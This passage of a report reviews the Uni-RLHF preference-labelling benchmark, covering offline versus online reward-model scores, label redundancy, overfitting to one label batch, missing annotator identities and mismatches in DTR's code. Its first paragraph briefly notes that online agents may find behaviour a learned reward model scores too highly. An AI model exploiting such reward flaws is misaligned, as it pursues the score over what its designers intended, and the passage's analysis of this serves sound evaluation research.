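Offline, the plain network scored slightly higher than the diffusion model on Hopper's medium-replay file (91.7 to 86.1). Online, it did far worse, and on HalfCheetah its agent scored below a random policy. An online agent soon encounters situations that the recordings don't cover, and may find behaviour that the reward model scores too highly. A ranking based on a fixed label set may therefore be a poor guide to which reward model to use online.

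Fixed sets may also contain many labels that add little to the score. With only 2 labelled pairs, Pang and colleagues' first diffusion method scored 72.5 on Hopper's medium file, compared with 74.5 with all 2,000. Labels mattered much more on medium-replay, where the score rose from 33.9 with 2 pairs to 78.3 with 50 and 87.5 with 2,000. Averaged over nine files, the method scored 76.9 with 50 pairs and 78.8 with 2,000, while the conditional version did slightly better with 50 pairs than with 2,000. This helps anyone with a small labelling budget but weakens the benchmark, because a method that makes better use of the other 1,950 labels has little room to score higher.

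Methods may also come to fit one batch of labels too closely. Each team sees how earlier methods scored on the same files, tries variations, and publishes what works. After enough attempts, some methods will do well partly because they fit quirks of these particular labels. Checking for this would require a second batch of labels for the same tasks, so the papers that reuse the first batch can't show whether it has happened. At ten seconds per label, collecting another 2,000 for each of the nine locomotion files would take about 50 hours. The organizers could keep this batch private and train submitted methods on it themselves, so that nobody could tune to it.

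### Are the labels and code still usable?

Pang and colleagues built on Uni-RLHF's code in 2025, and the PrefMoE team used its labels in 2026. The labels have therefore stayed in use longer than is usual for a conference project. The PrefMoE paper is about disagreement among annotators, and its reliance on these labels also suggests that no larger crowd-labelled set has replaced them, though it is weak evidence about whether anyone maintains the annotation platform.

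One of the PrefMoE team's experiments would be hard to repeat from the published files. The team trained each method on answers from 10, 25, 50 or 100 annotators to see how it performed with a more varied crowd. Repeating this requires knowing who gave each answer, but Uni-RLHF's published format has no field for annotator identity, and the PrefMoE paper doesn't explain how the team separated the annotators.

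Code for the methods themselves gets less care. The DTR code page shows nine commits, or saved changes, and lists no licence, so it is unclear what others may do with the code. Its sample command trains the reward model for 50 epochs, rather than the 100 given in the paper. Two teams would train different reward models if one followed the command and the other followed the paper, yet both would believe they had reproduced DTR.
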